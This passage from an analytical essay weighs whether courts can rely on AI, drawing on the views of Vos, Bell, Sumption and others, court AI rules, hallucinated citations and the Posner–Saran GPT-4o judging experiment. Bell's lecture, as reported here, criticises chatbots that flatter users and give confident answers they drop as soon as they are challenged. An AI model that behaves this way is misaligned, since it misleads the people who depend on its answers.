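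Proper checking can still save time. If a judge working alone would spend an hour on each case, the batch would take 1,000 hours, so ten-minute checks would save five-sixths of the time. Vos's worry is more convincing in complex cases, where checking a judgment may take as long as writing one. In simple cases, the danger is that a court under pressure will want to save the remaining 150 hours too by checking less.

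Sharp feared that a judge could spend the full ten minutes and still be misled. Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that she told an audience at Inner Temple in 2026 that an AI may produce attractive wording that "subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". She also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Rozenberg's report does not mention Vos, but Sharp's distinction between assistance and influence concerns the same line that Vos found hard to draw.

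Meliniotis would strictly limit judges' use of AI. He would let them use it to correct spelling and arithmetic, and perhaps to help express conclusions they had already reached. He would not let them use it to summarise the parties' arguments, because summarising involves choosing what matters. Without such limits, he argues, the judge gradually becomes the publisher of a decision instead of its author. He adds that judges who praise AI for improving their decisions will find it harder to explain why a human must still sign them. Vos is open to that objection because he wants judges to embrace AI and keep the final word.

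The judiciary has adopted a more permissive rule. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, Birss, as lead judge for AI, described its approach as "cautious but positive". AI is to support judicial decision-making, but it may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Rose quotes the central safeguard, under which the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work. Neither report connects the statement with Vos.

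This rule plainly forbids the judge with 1,000 recommendations from signing the list unread. It probably also forbids the one-minute check, because nobody can verify an award of damages in that time. Ten minutes might be enough in a simple case, if the judge does the reasoning rather than just looking for obvious mistakes. The judge also remains fully accountable under the rule, which answers Sharp's question about responsibility.

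Enforcing it is harder, because a litigant who receives a signed decision cannot tell whether the judge spent ten minutes on it or one. Brazil's requirement to record each use of AI would help a little, but the record would not show whether the judge had checked the output. Vos himself thought some judges would probably be tempted to use AI outside their guidance.

For now the judiciary has avoided the hardest version of the problem by starting with lower-risk work. It has piloted AI for transcription, redaction, summaries, chronologies and document analysis, and it allows only approved tools with web access disabled. But to be sure that a summary of 300 pages omits nothing important, a judge may have to read all 300. The pilots also measured how much human checking the tools need, which would show whether judges have time to do it, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports the figure.

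## Are AI decisions reliable and unbiased enough for the public to trust?

The less reliable an AI tool is, the more of its work a judge has to check. In his Sydney lecture of August 2026, Vos replied by name to Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales. Bell had argued his own position on the same ideas in lectures on arbitration and on company directors, though he was not replying to Vos.

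### Bell's reasons for caution

In *Fabrication and Delegation*, a speech to an arbitration conference in October 2025, Bell (2025) said he had been more cautious than most courts, in Australia or abroad, about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request). He accepted that it might make courts more efficient and perhaps even improve the quality of their work. But he thought its growing use fitted uneasily with the courts' reliance on judges and lawyers taking personal responsibility for what they write.

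Bell worried about documents that look authoritative, because judges respond well to them. He described an attempt to enforce in England a forged £70 million arbitration award, large parts of which were copied from a genuine judgment. Mr Justice Butcher recalled reading the application with some care, but he was not looking for fraud and let it past the first stage. The court discovered the forgery before anyone could collect the money. Bell said it was unclear whether the forger had used AI, but AI could plainly have produced the forgery.

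In *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (May 2026) based his "relatively conservative" approach on weaknesses including poor training data, biased algorithms, leaks of confidential information and hallucinations. He also disliked how chatbots flatter users and give confident answers that they withdraw as soon as someone challenges them.

He recalled two scandals that predate generative AI. Robodebt, an automated scheme, wrongly demanded money from Australian welfare recipients. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers, relying on faulty accounting software called Horizon. Human courts convicted those managers, so Horizon is an awkward example for anyone who trusts human judges to catch a machine's mistakes.

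### The New South Wales rules

Bell's court turned this caution into rules that took effect on 3 February 2025. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) bars anyone from using generative AI to write affidavits or witness statements, which should contain the witness's own evidence. Anyone who uses it for written submissions must confirm that every case cited exists, and may not rely on AI alone to check. Lawyers may still use it for chronologies, indexes and summaries, according to Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*. When Bell defended the rules in December 2024, he mainly wanted to keep hallucinations out of court, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute*.

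The rules still appear to be in force. In November 2025, Bell's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) invited lawyers to comment on them as part of a review, but the state's Local Court adopted them two months later. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules, still showed them as "currently under review" on 9 June 2026, and the court does not seem to have published a replacement since. Neighbouring Victoria is more receptive to AI. Guidance issued by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) in May 2026 begins by saying that AI can improve access to justice, and it lets people use AI to prepare court documents if they follow the guidance.

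### "At an early stage and improving very rapidly"

In Sydney, Vos summarised Bell's list fairly and then argued that many critics of AI ignore how fast it is improving. Bell had already partly accepted this. Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule* reports that he called himself "unapologetic" about his rules but said that better technology might answer some of his concerns. The two judges disagreed partly about timing. Bell wanted strict rules until the tools improved, whereas Vos thought lawyers who waited would lose the public's confidence.

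A more accurate AI tool can leave litigants better off even if judges check its work less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 case summaries and a wary judge catches 95 of them, leaving five. A better tool makes one mistake in 1,000, and the judge, who now trusts it, misses that one. This answers the objection to Vos's argument that better tools make people careless, if the tool has improved that much, which somebody has to measure.

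Vos also complained that critics say too little about AI's benefits, such as saving hours of tedious work on summaries, translations, transcripts and chronologies. His colleagues found that it had generally improved the documents litigants in person file. His complaint is fair about some critics but not about Bell, whose rules allow AI to be used for summaries and chronologies. Vos and Bell also differed little on confidentiality. Vos called it largely a human problem and cited the English guidance against judges putting private information into public chatbots. Bell's rules restrict the same practice.

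### Who is to blame for an invented case?

Vos's optimism about hallucinations was premature. In February 2026 he said they would very likely soon disappear, and in Edinburgh on 30 April he said events had largely disproved the sceptics who thought AI would never stop inventing cases. Eight days earlier, *The Guardian* had reported hallucinations in a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's largest law firms. Bell cited this in his May lecture, noting that such a firm presumably had the best technology available. In August, *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) called the misuse of generative AI "a fixture of Australian courtrooms".

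The number of court documents found to cite invented cases is a poor guide to how reliable the models are. Far more people now use AI to write court documents, so the number can rise even while each document becomes less likely to contain an invented case. A single bad document also cannot show how often AI makes errors, because accurate documents attract no attention.

In Sydney, Vos called the hallucination objection "entirely flawed" because lawyers are responsible for whatever they file, whether a trainee or a machine made the mistake. A High Court case from June 2025 supports him. In a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Either of them could have found the problem by looking up the cases.

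Bell would agree about the blame, since he had spoken of keeping "laziness" out of the profession. But Vos's reply works only when a competent person checks the AI's output before it reaches the court. A litigant in person may not know where to look up a case and has no professional licence to lose. When a machine makes the decision, no lawyer or judge checks the result. If an AI judge invented a precedent, it would not help the losing party that a careful lawyer would have spotted it. Vos has a good defence of lawyers who use AI, but it does not show that AI is reliable enough to decide cases.

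### The same appeal before 31 judges and a machine

Vos argued that courts already accept mistakes and bias from humans, and should be wary of "illogically holding AI to a different standard". Applying the same standard to both requires knowing how human judges perform. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) does not discuss Vos, but its results bear directly on his argument. Posner and Saran gave an AI model an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn.

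The appeal came from a real war crimes case. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of helping an army that attacked civilians. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction and others one that favoured overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was legally relevant, but the researchers regarded the defendant's character as irrelevant. They later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

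Posner and Saran used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They ran each of the four combinations 25 times, for a total of 100 decisions. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model to read with everything else, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

GPT-4o generally followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. They differed most clearly when the precedent favoured upholding the conviction. Judges given that precedent all upheld the unrepentant Serb's conviction, but only about 40% upheld the remorseful Croat's. GPT-4o upheld the Serb's conviction in 24 of 25 runs and the Croat's in all 25. The students decided much as GPT-4o did. In the other three combinations of precedent and defendant, the model and the judges upheld the conviction at fairly similar rates.

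None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did. But the judges had only an hour, so they may make fewer such mistakes in real cases.

Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still did not favour the sympathetic defendant, and its decisions no longer followed the precedent. Other models gave largely the same results on the original task.

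When the law and sympathy pointed in different directions, GPT-4o did not decide as human judges do. Whether it decided better depends on what one wants from a judge. Formalists think judges should apply the law whatever they feel about the parties, and they would prefer GPT-4o. Legal realists think judges also respond to morality, policy and the parties themselves, and some would say they should. Posner and Saran did not think GPT-4o was ready to be a judge, partly because it decided like a student.

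The experiment has limits. It used one unusual case with agreed facts, so nobody had to decide which witness was lying. The 31 judges were split across four combinations, so each group was very small. Running one model 100 times is also not like getting the opinions of 100 judges. The precedent was only persuasive, so the judges were free to reject it. The defendant's nationality changed along with his attitude, so the judges may have been responding to his remorse, or partly to whether he was a Croat or a Serb, and the influence of nationality would be much harder to defend.

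### One bias or many

Vos answered briefly that AI models are prone to bias, but so are humans, and that people should be aware of both. Bell had anticipated this reply ten months earlier, arguing that human bias is "less pernicious" because it is easier to detect and correct. People can watch which questions a judge asks and whether the judge listens to both sides, and training can help judges recognise their own prejudices. An AI may amplify the prejudices in the human writing it learned from. Bell cited an Amazon recruitment tool that learned to reject women, and research in which models gave worse advice when a question included names common among women and racial minorities.

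These are good reasons to worry about AI, but Posner and Saran's results cast doubt on the claim that human bias is easier to detect. The federal judges' reasons gave no sign of what had influenced them, and only a controlled experiment revealed it. A researcher can give a model the same case 25 times in an afternoon, changing only the defendant's name, which is roughly how scholars found the bias about names, but nobody can do this with a real judge.

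Engineers can change a model to try to correct its bias, but GPT-4o's response to the instruction about sympathy shows that simply telling it to behave differently may fail and may also disrupt something that was working.

Meliniotis also warned that a model's bias can affect every case. If 1,000 women each deserve £10,000 for an injury and a biased AI awards each of them £9,500, they lose £500,000 in total. If ten human judges instead share the cases equally, and nine are fair but the tenth awards women only £5,000, the total loss is the same but falls on only 100 women.

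Those 100 women before the biased judge are much worse off than anyone whose claim the AI decides. But £5,000 looks wrong to any lawyer who knows the usual figures, and an appeal would probably reach a fair judge. The AI's awards look normal because they match one another, and an appeal to the same system would produce the same £9,500. Later awards would copy the low figure. However, an auditor who resubmitted the claims with the sex changed would quickly find the AI's bias, and one successful correction would protect every future claimant, while the biased judge might sit for another 20 years.

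A shared bias is therefore worse than varied biases if nobody tests the system, but probably less harmful if independent auditors test it regularly and appeals go to a human. Vos admitted in Sydney that most countries have neither created the specialised models courts would need nor tested them for reliability and bias. This weakens his complaint about double standards. Human judges have usually spent decades in practice before appointment, and they give public reasons for their decisions, which other judges can overturn. Asking for published tests before an AI decides cases would not hold it to a higher standard than human judges.

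### Would the losers accept it?

Even an accurate, well-tested AI system would fail as a court if people did not accept its decisions. Lord Sumption argued in June 2026 that losing parties will find a result harder to accept if a machine appears to have produced it. According to Scottish Legal News, he believes judging depends partly on impression and on a "moral and emotional response", and he wanted judges to check AI's work for nuance and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy. The Scottish Legal News report does not connect his article with Vos.

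Sumption was right to focus on adverse decisions, since winners rarely complain about who decided the case. But he may have overestimated how much people welcome a judge's emotional response. In Posner and Saran's case, the remorseful officer would want a human judge, but the unrepentant one would do better with GPT-4o.

Vos expected litigants to trust machines once the machines had proved at least as reliable as humans. He said people already "happily accept" some machine-made decisions, and gave the example of eBay's largely automated system, which decides disputes within 24 hours. This shows that people will use an automated system for small purchases, but not that they are happy with it, because buyers and sellers who want to stay on the site have little choice. A buyer who loses £20 can also shop elsewhere or go to court, but someone who loses in court has nowhere else to go. The example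 would be more persuasive if Vos had shown how many people who lost eBay disputes thought the result was fair.

His other comparison was with speed cameras, which people once said nobody would accept. It shows why it is risky to predict what the public will never tolerate. But a camera only measures a car's speed, and a driver who disputes the offence can still go before a human court. A speaker at an event in February 2026 drew a similar distinction, saying that the British public "loves surveillance" but worries that AI will replace human judgment. Legal Cheek's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (2026) linked the remark to the reservations of Lord Reed, the Supreme Court's president.

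In Edinburgh, Vos relied on the attitudes of young people, who he said do not think justice has to come from "ageing humans" in "dusty court rooms" and are not hostile to quicker and cheaper decisions by machines. He may be right, but he cited no survey of what young people think about judges, only research on where people get their news. Being open to the idea also does not show how someone would react after losing a home or a job claim to a machine.

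Vos was less confident than these examples suggest. In the same speech he warned that machine-made decisions were likely to cause "high levels of dissatisfaction" unless courts introduced them carefully and by consent. He added in Sydney that a machine can reach a conclusion in seconds, while people may need days or months to accept it. Bell went further. He saw some force in the argument that enforcing an AI arbitrator's award could cause public concern even when both sides had agreed to it, partly because nobody can hold an AI to account as they can a human.

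There is a little evidence from courts. Bell reported that Taiwan's judicial authorities planned to let judges use AI to draft criminal judgments, but postponed the plan because of public concern. This supports Sumption, especially since the AI would only have assisted the judges. But defendants in criminal cases may go to prison, so the reaction is weak evidence of how the public would view AI decisions about small debts. In Frankfurt, the district court uses an AI tool to help draft judgments in some 10,000 to 15,000 air passenger claims a year, with a judge making the final decision. These claims are much closer to the routine disputes Vos had in mind, though Bell gave no evidence of what the passengers thought.

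Some judges are ready to go further in minor cases. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, saw "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple matters such as parking disputes. Vos is probably right that people would accept an AI decision on a parking ticket. For serious cases, Sumption's prediction is safer until someone tests it.

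The English courts could begin to test public trust now, using the algorithm that already sets instalments in the online money claims service. They could compare how often people challenge its figures with how often they challenge those set by a human official. The stakes are low, but the comparison would involve real litigants who had received an answer they did not want.
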